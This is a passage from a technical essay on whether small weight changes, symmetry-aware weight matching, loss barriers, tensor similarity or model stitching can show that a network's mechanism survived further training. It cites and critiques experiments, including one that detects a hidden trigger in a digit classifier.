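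The second effect is the most relevant to mechanisms. In an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model, the strongest singular directions hardly rotated during RL and rotated considerably more during supervised fine-tuning. Part of this follows from the size of the update. An update ΔW can't change any singular value by more than its spectral norm ‖ΔW‖₂. It also limits how far the space spanned by the k strongest directions can turn:

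sin(angle) ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / γ

where γ is the gap between the k-th singular value and the next one. Stable singular directions make it less likely that RL reorganised the whole matrix. But a mechanism may depend on an input direction that the matrix stretches only weakly. An update can transform the output for that input without disturbing the strongest directions.

Separate runs also do not all change the same set of weights. The team compared five RL runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-weight model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that both had changed by the number that at least one had changed. In the block they examined, the result was 55% to 60%, depending on the matrix, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The overlap was greater than chance, but 40% to 45% of the weights changed in a pair of runs were changed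 by only one of them.

Training can also succeed by changing entirely separate sets of weights. Zhu and colleagues split a model's weights into two halves according to how much each weight contributes to the strongest singular directions, then trained each half with the other frozen. After 320 steps, the average score on four mathematics tests was 53.8% for the half with the larger contributions and 55.4% for the other, compared with 57.4% when they trained all the weights.

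In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues rotated the value coordinates in some attention layers before training, and in one layer also reordered the heads. Both changes preserve the network's function. In those layers, the positions of the weights that training changed matched those from an ordinary run no better than chance, while the other layers still matched well. They take this as strong causal evidence that the pretrained structure steers the updates.

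This result also has a simpler explanation. Reordering renumbers the heads, and rotation spreads each old coordinate over many new ones, so the positions of the changed weights would stop matching even if training had altered the computation in exactly the same way. The experiment is therefore better evidence that which weights change depends on the choice of coordinates, which the network's function doesn't determine.

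### What happens when two sparse updates are combined

Merging two models can sharply reduce performance even when few of their weights changed in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues averaged the weights of DeepScaleR, trained on mathematics, and DeepCoder, trained on programming, which separate RL runs had produced from the same base model. In this pair, 66% of the weights were unchanged in both models and only 1.9% had moved in opposite directions. But the merged model scored 15.2% on a programming test, compared with DeepCoder's 36.6%. If sparse updates left the rest of the network's computation intact, combining these two should have been fairly easy.

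Averaging two 7-billion-weight mathematics models produced a model that did worse than the base they both started from. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the two models scored 72.5% and 80.1%, their base scored 71.5%, and the averaged model scored 63.0%. Merging two supervised models of the same size worked well, but at 1.5 billion weights every merging method tested lowered the average score on the harder problems.

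Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to independent RL runs finding separate "shortcuts" through the network. They base this partly on the cosine between two models' updates, which was close to zero in nearly every layer. A cosine near zero is compatible with the overlap in positions that Zhu and colleagues found. For example, the updates (1, 1, 0, 0) and (1, −1, 0, 0) change the same two weights but have a cosine of 0. However, models with perpendicular updates could still use the same circuits, just as perpendicular steering vectors can support the same behaviour.

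The benchmark scores are also questionable. DeepCoder gets 57.3% on MATH but only 4.8% on GSM8K, whose problems are much easier. This suggests that the grader failed to parse many of its answers or that the answers were cut off. Some of the losses after merging could have the same cause. The experiments still give a reason not to assume that behaviour will survive a small, sparse change, but they don't identify a mechanism that merging destroyed.

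### How many tiny changes add up

Suppose a network's output is a weighted sum of n hidden neurons:

y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + vₙhₙ

Let each h be either 1 or −1, and let each weight v have size 1/√n with a random sign. The terms partly cancel, so y typically has a size of about 1. Suppose every weight then changes by 1/n, in whichever direction raises y for this input. Each change is a fraction 1/√n of the weight's size, but the changes add up, so y rises by n × 1/n = 1.

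With 10,000 neurons, changing each weight by 1% can change the output by as much as its typical original size, if the changes all push the output in the same direction. With a million neurons, 0.1% is enough. If the changes had random signs, they would mostly cancel, and the output of the 10,000-neuron network would typically move by only 1% of its typical original size. The effect therefore depends on whether the changes add up on the inputs in question, which can't be determined from their size alone. This is the rank-one effect again, applied to a single output.

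Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019) studied an extreme version in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. In lazy training, a network fits its training data although its weights hardly move. It then behaves almost like its linear approximation around the starting weights θ₀:

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·Δ

In lazy training, each hidden neuron responds almost as it did before, but the network's output function is new. "On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming" showed that this depends on how the output is scaled and doesn't require an unusually wide network. Common image classifiers performed worse when trained this way, so lazy training is unlikely to explain most successful learning. But it does prove that a network can learn a new function while staying close to its old weights.

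A recent experiment on language models is closer to post-training. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, compared the 32-bit weights that RL updates with the rounded bfloat16 copy that generates the answers. If both are converted to bfloat16, every weight is identical, yet the 32-bit version could score 12 to 50 percentage points lower than the rounded copy.

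They also tried random rounding, in which a number a quarter of the way up from one value the format can store to the next is rounded up with a probability of one quarter and down otherwise. Random rounding can move a weight by up to the whole gap between neighbouring values, and ordinary rounding by at most half of it, but ordinary rounding changed the predictions much more. The average difference in a token's log-probability between the 32-bit and rounded versions grew to between 0.10 and 0.45 under ordinary rounding and stayed around 0.01 under random rounding.

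The explanation is the same as in the weighted sum. Ordinary rounding repeatedly holds back updates in the directions that training favours, so the errors add up. Random errors mostly cancel, but they can still ruin a model, as Altaf's shows, because some of their effects grow with the square of their size and don't average out.

Gao and Gao ran most of their configurations with only one random seed, and their most dramatic result calls for caution. On 64 logic puzzles, a single training step raised the 32-bit model's accuracy from 17% to 84%, while the rounded model stayed at 19% for three steps. But even with random rounding, a longer run needed about 20 steps to reach 79% on puzzles it hadn't trained on, so the single step may have fixed something simple, such as the form of the answer. These results show that tiny weight changes can change behaviour a lot, but Gao and Gao didn't examine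 whether the models solve the puzzles by different methods.

### New functions from frozen weights

Older experiments left almost all of a network's weights unchanged. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) started with image classifiers whose weights were random and trained only the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers, which make up less than 1% of such a network's parameters. A very deep network reached 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, where guessing gives 10%.

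In *Supermasks in Superposition* (2020), Wortsman and colleagues kept the random weights of one network fixed and learned a separate mask for each task that specifies which connections to use. The same weights could support thousands of tasks. Someone who had only the weights couldn't tell which task the network was performing.

These networks began with random weights and had no useful mechanism to lose, so the experiments don't show how often further training replaces an existing one. Steering vectors and the 13-coefficient updates from the previous section are closer modern equivalents because they start with a trained model.

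### When a small change is good evidence

One can reply that nobody treats the parameter criterion as proof. A small change makes survival more likely, and without other evidence it is reasonable to assume that a mechanism is still there. This reply has some merit. Further training starts with a working mechanism and often creates no pressure to dismantle it. The random-rounding experiment also shows that many small changes barely affect a model's predictions.

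Assuming by default that a mechanism survived further training seems reasonable only if the new training barely involves that mechanism, because weight updates depend on the training inputs. If a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, the updates are computed from the same kind of requests that the earlier mechanism handled. Researchers usually want to know about mechanisms like this one, for which the assumption is weakest. Comparing circuits before and after reinforcement learning tests more directly whether a mechanism survived.

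A change can also be small enough to settle the matter by itself, but the required size is tiny. For any input x,

‖ΔWx‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ ‖x‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖ ‖x‖

In the 4,096-wide random matrix, a relative weight change of ε can therefore change the output by up to 64ε, relative to its original size. The relative weight change of 0.0014 that *Sparse but Critical* found after RL could change the output by up to 9%. The smallest average change in Wang's pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, 0.006, could change it by up to 38%. These are worst cases for a single matrix, and a language model has hundreds of matrices.

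Errors can also grow on their way through the network. If an earlier change turns a layer's input x into x′, the layer's output changes by

W′x′ − Wx = W(x′ − x) + ΔWx′

The first term is the earlier error passing through the old weights, and the second is the new error. If each of 20 layers could magnify an error by a factor of 1.5, the upper bound on the first error would grow by a factor of more than 3,000. A general bound based on the size of the weight changes therefore soon becomes too loose to be useful, even if the actual errors stay small.

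To argue from small weight changes that a mechanism was kept, one must show that the changes have little effect in the directions the mechanism uses. Suppose an attention head finds the right earlier token because that token's score is 5 and the next best is 3. If the updates never change this difference of 2 by more than 0.1 on the relevant inputs, the head will still rank the right token first. If they can change it by 3, the head may rank another token first. Either case can occur with the same relative weight change.

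To make this argument, a researcher would need to specify the mechanism's steps, the inputs on which it should work, and how much error each step can tolerate. They would then have to measure how ΔW affects the vectors that reach each step in the post-trained model, including changes that come from outside the circuit. They would also need to check that later layers still use the result, since a mechanism can keep producing the same values after later layers stop using them. All of this requires running the model on well-chosen inputs, which the parameter criterion was supposed to make unnecessary.

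## Comparing weights up to symmetry

One proposed repair keeps the comparison in the weights but first undoes any reordering, rescaling or rotation. Let θ_A and θ_B be the weights of two networks. Instead of the ordinary distance between them, the repaired criterion uses the smallest distance that any symmetry g can achieve:

d_sym(θ_A, θ_B) = min over g of ‖θ_A − gθ_B‖

If the minimum is zero, a symmetry turns one network into the other, and the criterion counts them as sharing a mechanism. Finding the minimum requires a search called weight matching, which researchers developed mainly to merge separately trained networks.

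### Matching neurons layer by layer

The best-known method comes from *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022). It reorders the neurons of network B to bring B's weights as close as possible to A's. Reordering doesn't change the overall size of B's weights, so minimizing the distance is the same as maximizing the dot product between the two networks' flattened lists of weights.

With one hidden layer, we score each pair of neurons, one from A and one from B, by adding the dot product of their incoming weights to the dot product of their outgoing weights. We then match the neurons one-to-one so that the total score is as high as possible. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly and quickly.

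As an example, let A be the earlier network 3·ReLU(x₁) + 5·ReLU(x₂), and let B be the copy with its two neurons swapped. The scores are:

| | B's neuron 1 | B's neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A's neuron 1 | 15 | 10 |
| A's neuron 2 | 26 | 15 |

Pairing neurons with the same number gives a total of 30, and pairing them crosswise gives 36. The algorithm therefore swaps B's neurons back, which reduces the distance from √12 (about 3.5) to zero.

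In a deeper network, the outgoing weights of one layer are the incoming weights of the next, so the scores for a layer depend on how its neighbours are ordered. If P_ℓ is the reordering of layer ℓ, the table of scores for that layer is

W_ℓᴬ P_ℓ₋₁ (W_ℓᴮ)ᵀ + (W_ℓ₊₁ᴬ)ᵀ P_ℓ₊₁ W_ℓ₊₁ᴮ

The algorithm handles one layer at a time:

1. Start with every neuron of B in its original place.
2. Go through the hidden layers in random order. For each one, keep the other layers fixed, calculate the scores and solve the assignment problem.
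3. Repeat until the orderings stop changing.

Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the procedure always stops, because no step lowers the total agreement and there are only finitely many orderings. But it can stop when reordering any single layer wouldn't improve the agreement, even though reordering two layers together would. They also prove that finding the best orderings for all layers jointly is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, and that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within a fixed factor of the best. ResNet50, a common image classifier, has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ possible orderings. A good match may therefore exist even if the search doesn't find one.

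The method takes seconds to minutes and needs no data, but it only handles reordering. Suppose B's copy of the neuron that reads x₁ also has its incoming weight multiplied by 10 and its outgoing weight divided by 10. The search still finds the right pairing, but the remaining distance is 9.4, which is 157% of the total size of A's weights (6), even though the two networks compute the same function by the same steps.

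Matching networks in pairs can also give inconsistent results when there are more than two. If one search matches A's neurons to B's, another B's to C's and a third C's to A's, following a neuron through all three matchings may lead to a different neuron in A. Whether two networks have the same mechanism shouldn't depend on which other networks they are compared through. Crisostomi avoids this problem when merging networks by using a shared coordinate system.

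### Testing a match with loss barriers

The distance that remains after matching is hard to interpret, so researchers usually test a match by mixing the two networks. They move along the straight line (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B, with λ going from 0 to 1, and measure the loss at each point. The loss barrier is

max over λ of L((1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B) − ½(L(θ_A) + L(θ_B))

This definition assumes the two endpoints have similar losses. If the barrier is close to zero, the networks have linear mode connectivity.

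Two copies of the same network can have a barrier between them if their neurons are in different orders. Halfway between the two-neuron network and its swapped copy, every first-layer weight is ½ and both outgoing weights are 4. On the input (2, −1), this mixture outputs 4, while both endpoints output 6. Swapping the neurons back makes the endpoints identical and removes the barrier.

Ainsworth and colleagues trained pairs of networks from different random starts. After matching, the barrier disappeared for simple networks that classify handwritten digits and for widened ResNets on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the barrier fell by 67%. ResNets of standard width still had a barrier between them on CIFAR-10. The search may have missed a good ordering, or the networks may differ by more than ordering.

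### Matching attention heads

Transformers need a larger search, because attention heads have continuous symmetries as well as an arbitrary order. Zhang and colleagues match MLP neurons by solving an assignment problem, then rotate the coordinates inside each head, using a formula that gives the best rotation directly. They report that this improves the merging of language and vision models. However, their derivation uses the original transformer. In a model with rotary position encoding, a general rotation of the queries and keys would change the function.

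Tran and colleagues cover both cases. They first pair the heads by comparing two products, W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V, which don't depend on the coordinates inside a head. (With rotary encoding, the first product describes a head's scores only for tokens at distance zero, so the pairing ignores some of what the head does.) They then look for the change of coordinates U that minimises

‖W_Qᴬ − U W_Qᴮ‖² + ‖W_Kᴬ − (Uᵀ)⁻¹ W_Kᴮ‖²

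and do the same for the values and outputs. Without rotary encoding, U can be any invertible matrix, so they start from the best rotation and improve it by gradient descent. With rotary encoding, the problem splits into a separate small problem for each plane, and each of these requires a search over only one number.

The method was tested on six-layer image and text classifiers. The first attention layer of each was re-randomised, and only that layer was retrained. Repeating this several times produced models that differed only in that layer. The table shows how much of the loss barrier between these models remained after each stage, averaged within each of eight combinations of dataset and position encoding.

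| Alignment | Share of the original barrier left |
|---|---|
| Heads reordered | 62% to 91% |
| Heads reordered and rotated | 10% to 16% |
| Full method | 7% to 12% |

Most of the barrier therefore came from the coordinates inside the heads. Each model's four heads can be ordered in 24 ways, and when these orderings were ranked from lowest to highest loss barrier, the chosen one ranked on average between second and fifth. So the alignment that brings the weights closest isn't always the one that makes the networks most compatible.

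The results were much worse when Tran and colleagues re-randomised and retrained the entire transformer. Pairs of models became linearly connected on small datasets, but not on ImageNet or any of the three large text collections they tried. The researchers don't rule out connecting these models, because nobody has a general way to prove that an alignment is the best one.

### Why alignment cannot remove a false match

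Even a perfect search would repair only one of the two errors of the parameter criterion. Leaving every weight where it is counts as a symmetry, which we can write as e. A minimum over all symmetries can't be larger than the value for this one, so

d_sym(θ_A, θ_B) = min over g of ‖θ_A − gθ_B‖ ≤ ‖θ_A − eθ_B‖ = ‖θ_A − θ_B‖

Suppose the parameter criterion accepts any pair whose distance is at most t. Alignment cannot increase the distance, so any pair that passes before alignment also passes afterwards, and every false match is still accepted. The same argument applies to cosine similarity or any other score that a search maximises over the symmetries, because the search can always leave the weights unchanged. It also applies to the layer-by-layer algorithm, which starts with every neuron in place and never accepts a worse arrangement.

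Alignment can even create a false match. Compare 3·ReLU(x₁) + 5·ReLU(x₂) with 5·ReLU(x₁) + 3·ReLU(x₂). Before alignment, the distance between their weights is 47% of the norm of either network's weights. Swapping the second network's neurons makes the outgoing weights agree and the incoming weights disagree, which reduces the distance to 33%. A test that accepts distances up to 40% would reject this pair before alignment but wrongly accept it afterwards.

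Searching for the best neuron ordering before comparing weights removes differences in ordering from the distance. This may make a stricter tolerance useful for separately trained networks, where ordering accounts for much of the distance. But a model and its ordinary fine-tuned copy usually share coordinates already, so the search changes nothing and the aligned distance equals the plain one. For such a pair, any stricter tolerance would work just as well without the search.

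### Whether a loss barrier reveals a different mechanism

A loss barrier depends on what the networks compute, so it could in principle reveal a difference that the distance between their weights misses. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) conjectures that two trained networks use different mechanisms if no symmetry can remove the barrier between them.

They use "mechanism" to mean the features of the input that a network relies on. They call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave both models' performance intact. For example, one model might recognise an object by its shape and another by its background, so only the first would still work on a new background. This definition is broader than one based on the steps a network carries out. A lookup table for addition and a procedure that carries digits rely on the same inputs,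 so they would count as similar.

To create models that rely on different features, the team added a small box to CIFAR-10 photographs, whose position indicated the correct category. Networks trained on these pictures learned to use the box. The team then fine-tuned them on photographs without boxes. With small or medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network generally stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the network stopped relying on the box. A barrier also appeared, even at small learning rates, if every picture in the first round of training had a box, because those networks had learned nothing about the photographs themselves and so had no other mechanism to use.

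In another experiment, the team fine-tuned such networks on only 2,500 clean photographs. The table shows accuracy on four kinds of test picture. For the last column, the team replaced the photograph but kept the box, so a high score means the network follows the box. The "barrier method" is a technique the team designed to move a network away from its old mechanism.

| Pictures with a box in first training | Fine-tuning | No box | Correct box | Random box | Wrong photograph, box kept |
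|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| 60% | Medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| 60% | Barrier method | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |
| 90% | Small learning rate | 64.7% | 97.9% | 15.3% | 90.7% |
| 90% | Medium learning rate | 67.2% | 95.4% | 49.6% | 46.6% |
| 90% | Barrier method | 67.9% | 72.5% | 68.1% | 13.1% |

This is good evidence that a mechanism can survive fine-tuning that doesn't use it. On clean photographs, the networks in the first three rows look almost the same, but two of them still follow the box when it conflicts with the picture. In these experiments, the absence of a barrier went together with survival.

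The evidence that barriers identify a change of mechanism is weaker. A large learning rate moves the weights further, which could cause both the barrier and the loss of the old mechanism. The barrier method creates a barrier and also trains the network to represent pictures with and without boxes similarly. The team found that both parts mattered, so the method's success doesn't isolate the effect of the barrier. They proved the conjecture only for a network with one hidden layer and simplified data.

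*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) provides independent support from language models. It examines text classifiers fine-tuned on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions mean the same, and whether a sentence is grammatical. On each task, the classifiers formed clusters, with large barriers between clusters but not within them, and the clusters handled specially designed test sentences differently. On the first task, one cluster largely ignored word order on unfamiliar text, while another relied on rules of thumb about syntax. Since the classifiers started from pretrained weights and ordinary fine-tuning doesn't shuffle neurons, differences in neuron order are unlikely to explain the barriers.

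If the alignment is incomplete, a barrier can appear even between networks that share a mechanism. Take a ReLU neuron with incoming weight 1 and outgoing weight 3, and a rescaled copy with weights 10 and 0.3. Both compute the same function, but halfway between them the weights are 5.5 and 1.65, which makes the neuron's contribution about three times too large. Lubana and colleagues argue that symmetries other than reordering are unlikely to matter much for networks found by ordinary training. That may be right for their image classifiers, but in the transformers that Tran and colleagues tested, reordering the heads removed only a small part of the barrier.

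The width results also make barriers hard to interpret. Ainsworth and colleagues found that the barrier between matched ResNets shrank as they made the networks wider. Narrow networks may differ in mechanism where wide ones trained on the same task do not, or the search may have failed to find the symmetry that aligns the narrow ones. For the same reason, Tran and colleagues' failure to remove the barriers between large language models doesn't show that separately trained language models work differently.

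The absence of a barrier is weaker evidence still. Suppose the last layer of a network computes

a·(evidence from the box) + b·(evidence from the shape)

and the two kinds of evidence always agree in the training data. A model with a = 1 and b = 0 relies entirely on the box, and one with a = 0 and b = 1 relies entirely on the shape. Every mixture of the two gives the same correct answers, so there is no barrier. More generally, if two networks differ only in their last layer, the output changes linearly along the line between them. With the usual loss functions, which are convex, the loss can then never rise above the higher of the two endpoints, however differently the models use their features. Lubana and colleagues acknowledge exceptions in which models with different mechanisms are linearly connected, but describe them as mainly theoretical.

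Connected networks can also differ in practice. Ainsworth and colleagues trained two image classifiers on different parts of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories. The first was trained on 20% of the examples from the first 50 categories and 80% of those from the rest, and the second on the reverse. After matching, the network made by averaging their weights had a lower test loss than either classifier.

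Curved paths are even less informative. Lubana and colleagues show that if networks have enough spare parameters, a continuous path of low loss always connects two that solve the same task, whatever mechanisms they use. In their experiments, a simple quadratic curve connected models that relied on the box with models that didn't. So only barriers on a straight line give information about mechanisms, and those barriers depend on which test data the researcher uses to measure the loss.

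### Tensor similarity

Another approach is to compare quantities that symmetries don't change, instead of searching for the best alignment. The proof about false matches doesn't cover this approach. Suppose a ReLU neuron has incoming weight 0.01 and outgoing weight 100. Raising the incoming weight to 0.02 doubles everything the neuron contributes, but changes the weights by only 0.01% of their size. Searching for the best alignment can't increase this distance. But the product of the two weights, which rescaling doesn't affect, doubles from 1 to 2.

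Gonzalez and colleagues extend this idea to whole networks with a measure called tensor similarity. It requires a special architecture, in which each MLP layer computes

D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx))

This is a gated MLP block without the SiLU function. Because the layer only multiplies and adds, each of its outputs is a polynomial in the inputs:

y_k = Σ A_kij x_i x_j, where A_kij = Σ_h D_kh L_hi R_hj

The first sum runs over all pairs of inputs i and j, and the second over all neurons h. Adding a constant 1 to the inputs lets the polynomial include linear and constant terms. Reordering the neurons only changes the order of the terms in the second sum, and when neurons are rescaled the scale factors cancel, so neither changes the tensor of numbers A_kij.

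Since x₁x₂ equals x₂x₁, only the sum of A_k12 and A_k21 affects the output, and training could divide that sum between them in any way. Replacing both entries with their average, a step called symmetrisation, removes this last ambiguity. Two layers then have the same tensor exactly when they compute the same polynomial. Tensor similarity is a cosine between the symmetrised tensors, and it equals 1 exactly when the two functions are the same up to a positive factor.

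A deep network's tensor would be too large to store, so the calculation passes a small matrix of agreement scores from one layer to the next. The team weights the entries so that the result reflects how well the outputs agree on average when every input is an independent, normally distributed random number.

### Detecting the hidden trigger

The house-number classifier with the hidden trigger was the main test of whether tensor similarity finds changes that other measures miss. Gonzalez and colleagues saved the model repeatedly before and after adding the trigger to 10% of the training pictures. They subtracted the average similarity between the two phases from the average similarity within each phase. A larger difference means the measure separates the phases more clearly.

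| Measure | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean pictures | 0.09 |
| Cosine of the weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity, whole model | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, output for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on pictures with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity did better than comparing weights or running the model on clean pictures, and an auditor could calculate it for each of the ten digits without knowing the trigger. The result for the digit 9, which the trigger was meant to produce, was clearer than for the whole model. Running the model on pictures with the trigger worked best, but that requires knowing the trigger.

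The team also trained a classifier on all ten digits, continued training it without any 9s, and then added them back. The tensor for the digit 9 changed during the training without 9s and returned towards its earlier state once they were added back, while the tensors for the other digits changed much less. The method can therefore locate a change in a particular output, but it doesn't identify which steps changed. The team considers its evidence for detecting changes stronger than its evidence for tracing them to components.

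Both classifiers had a single layer of this special kind. Tensor similarity also showed distinct training phases in a two-layer language model with 2.9 million weights. Other measures blurred these phases, but there was no known change to check them against. The method doesn't apply to current language models because they use softmax and SiLU. Gonzalez and colleagues point to evidence that multiplicative architectures can perform nearly as well as standard ones, but even if developers adopted them, the measure still couldn't be applied to existing models.

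### What tensor similarity counts as the same

Tensor similarity needs no data, but it still depends on a choice of inputs. It assumes random inputs, which look nothing like photographs or text, so the score gives weight to inputs the model will never receive. The team tested how much this matters by training small networks on nine kinds of input. For eight of them, tensor similarity had a correlation above 0.9 with the similarity of the actual outputs. The correlation was 0.61 for the ninth, in which one input was always −10. Many of that network's weights had no effect on its outputs but still affected the score.

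A score close to 1 also guarantees much less than a score of exactly 1. For a linear layer, the score is the cosine between the weight matrices, so the rank-one update that transformed the output for one input direction would still score about 0.9999. Because the score averages over random inputs, a large change in a single direction barely affects it, as with relative weight change. Tensor similarity can therefore expose some false matches, but a high score doesn't rule them out.

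An exact score of 1 has a different limitation, because it establishes only that the functions agree. Here are two ways to multiply two numbers:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

A layer with one neuron can multiply x₁ by x₂ directly. A layer with two neurons can square their sum and subtract the square of their difference. The steps are different, but the symmetrised tensors are identical, so the similarity is 1. If further training replaced the first method with the second, tensor similarity would not reveal the change.

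In deeper networks, by contrast, two networks that compute the same function can get a low similarity score. Full symmetrisation takes too much computation there, so Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise each layer separately. Suppose one two-layer network squares x₁ and x₂ and then multiplies the squares, while another multiplies x₁ by x₂ and then squares the product. Both compute x₁²x₂², but the layer-by-layer calculation they give for these networks yields a similarity of 0, the same as for functions with nothing in common. The score does distinguish the two mechanisms here, but only because it depends on how the computation is divided between layers, so the result isn't evidence that the networks behave differently.

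### How close is close enough

An exact test for identity up to symmetry can confirm that someone only rotated or reordered a model, but it has little use in post-training. Once training changes a single answer, no symmetry can connect the complete networks, so the test finds a difference after any successful training.

A researcher could apply the exact test to one component instead, for example by comparing a head's query-key and value-output products. But exact equality is rare even for components because most kinds of further training slightly change nearly every matrix, so a practical test needs a tolerance.

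The weights alone aren't enough to set that tolerance. Altaf's ruined copy of Qwen3-0.6B is no further from the base model than the working assistant is. Both started with the base model's numbering, so alignment should barely change either distance. A tolerance wide enough to include the working model would also include the ruined one.

One possible way to justify the tolerance is the previous section's argument, which is based on how much error each step of the mechanism can have and still work. The tolerance would then differ between mechanisms and between directions in weight space.

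The alternative is to calibrate the measure on known cases. A researcher would collect pairs of models in which the mechanism survived and pairs in which it didn't, choose the tolerance that best separates them, and test it on new pairs. Lubana and colleagues came close to this in their experiments with boxes in photographs, because they could move or remove the box to determine what each network relied on. But the tolerance could be no more reliable than the tests used to sort the pairs. Researchers would also have to recheck it for each new kind of model or training, since a tolerance that works for supervised fine-tuning of image classifiers may fail for reinforcement learning of language models.

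## Model stitching and why a successful stitch can mislead

The other proposed fix, model stitching, feeds the output of one network's lower layers into another network's upper layers instead of comparing weights. If the upper layers work as well with this input as with input from their own lower layers, the two sets of lower layers presumably do equivalent work.

### How to stitch two networks

The network that supplies the lower layers is the sender, and the one that supplies the upper layers is the receiver. The procedure has five steps:

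1. Cut each network at a chosen layer. Keep the sender's layers up to the cut and the receiver's layers after it.
2. Freeze the weights of both parts.
3. Insert a small trainable map, the stitch, between them. It is usually affine, which means that it multiplies the sender's state by a matrix and adds a constant vector.
4. Train only the stitch, on labelled examples, so that the combined network answers correctly.
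5. Compare its accuracy on new examples with that of the intact receiver.

If A(x) is the sender's state at the cut and U is the receiver's upper part, the stitched network computes

U(S·A(x) + c)

and training adjusts only S and c. In an image classifier, the state is usually a grid of positions, and the stitch applies the same matrix at each one. In a transformer, it applies the same matrix to each token. When the stitched network is about as accurate as the receiver, researchers call the two networks stitchable at that layer.

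Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, trace model stitching to Lenc and Vedaldi, who introduced it in 2015 to study whether two networks' representations are equivalent. In 2021, Csiszárik and colleagues proposed it as a general measure of functional similarity. That year, both they and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak found that networks trained on the same task under different settings could be stitched with little loss of accuracy. Bansal's team connected this result to what they called the Anna Karenina hypothesis, that all successful networks learn roughly the same internal representations.

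The best argument for stitching is that a linear stitch corrects for the symmetries that make weight comparisons unreliable. Suppose the receiver is a copy of the sender with the neurons at the cut reordered by a permutation matrix P. Its state there is P·A(x), so choosing S = P makes the stitched network identical to the receiver. If the copy's state is instead rotated by Q, S = Q works the same way. Reorderings in other layers don't matter, because they leave the state at the cut unchanged.

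A stitch handles rescaling just as easily. Weight matching could not fully align the copy of 3·ReLU(x₁) + 5·ReLU(x₂) that had its neurons swapped and the x₁ neuron scaled up by a factor of ten. The stitch with rows (0, 1) and (10, 0) maps the original's hidden state exactly to the copy's.

Stitching also runs the networks, so unlike weight matching it can respond to a small weight change that ruins a computation.

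### One linear map for ten clusters

A stitch can learn many maps that aren't symmetries. For a state with 512 entries, S has 262,144 free numbers, about twice as many as there are independent ways to rotate the state. S can stretch some directions, delete others and mix the rest. Training optimizes S for correct answers, whether or not it resembles a reordering or a rotation.

Consider a classifier with ten categories. Suppose the sender's states for each category cluster around an average, and call these averages m₁ to m₁₀. Suppose also that the receiver gives the right answer for category i whenever its state is close to some target tᵢ. Let M be the matrix with the ten averages as its columns, and T the matrix with the ten targets as its columns. If the averages are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, we can choose

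S = T(MᵀM)⁻¹Mᵀ

Then SM = T(MᵀM)⁻¹MᵀM = T, so S maps every average to its target, whatever the targets are. Ten random vectors with 512 entries are linearly independent with probability one, so the condition on the averages is easy to meet.

Suppose a network that encodes only colour represents red as (1, 0) and green as (1, 1). A digit classifier outputs zero for the state (0, 2) and one for (3, 1). The matrix with rows (0, 3) and (2, −1) sends red to zero and green to one. The matrix with rows (3, −3) and (1, 1) sends red to one and green to zero. Both stitches are perfect, and neither requires the colour network to represent anything about digits. With ten categories there are 3,628,800 ways to assign clusters to targets, and a linear map exists for each.

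A real state mᵢ + e differs from its cluster's average mᵢ by some scatter e. The stitch sends this state to tᵢ + Se, which the receiver still handles correctly if Se is small enough. S discards any part of e that is perpendicular to all ten averages. If the scatter is equally strong in all 512 directions, this removes about 98% of e's squared length. The stitch can magnify what remains if the averages are nearly linearly dependent, so the trick works best when the clusters are well separated.

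This construction applies to a cut just before the final layer of an image classifier, where the state is a single vector. At earlier cuts, the stitch has less freedom because it must use the same matrix at every position in the grid, but more of the receiver's layers remain to process its output. Finding out how far the problem extends to these earlier cuts requires experiments.

### Stitching colours into a digit classifier

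Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained networks to use different information. They coloured the backgrounds of handwritten digits so that each digit had its own colour, such as red for every zero and green for every one. They trained one network to rely on the digit's shape and others to rely on the colour, using altered versions of these pictures. They then stitched the networks together using the unaltered coloured pictures, in which shape and colour both identify the digit.

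Every sender tested could be stitched into the shape network at every layer, and each stitched network was more accurate than the shape network alone. One sender had been trained only on plain patches of colour. However, the pictures still contained digits, so some information about shape might have passed through a colour network that didn't use it.

To rule this out, the team trained and tested the stitch on plain colours, with no digits in the images, using a receiver that had learned from grey digits. The correct answer was the category assigned to the colour. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every cut, which shows that the upper layers of a digit classifier will sort colours perfectly if a simple map puts them in a suitable form. The receiver's own accuracy on digits was 99.0%, but the two percentages come from different images, so they don't show that colour is better than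 shape.

A stitch can succeed without a sender. Smith and colleagues drew ten random vectors, added noise to make 6,000 examples around each, and used these examples in place of a sender's states. The examples stitched successfully into the shape network, and accuracy fell when the researchers added enough noise to make the clusters overlap. In another test, they cut one digit classifier and stitched it back together with every label moved up by one, so that a picture of a seven counted as an eight. This also worked, especially at later layers, although a network that tells sevens from eights must represent them differently.

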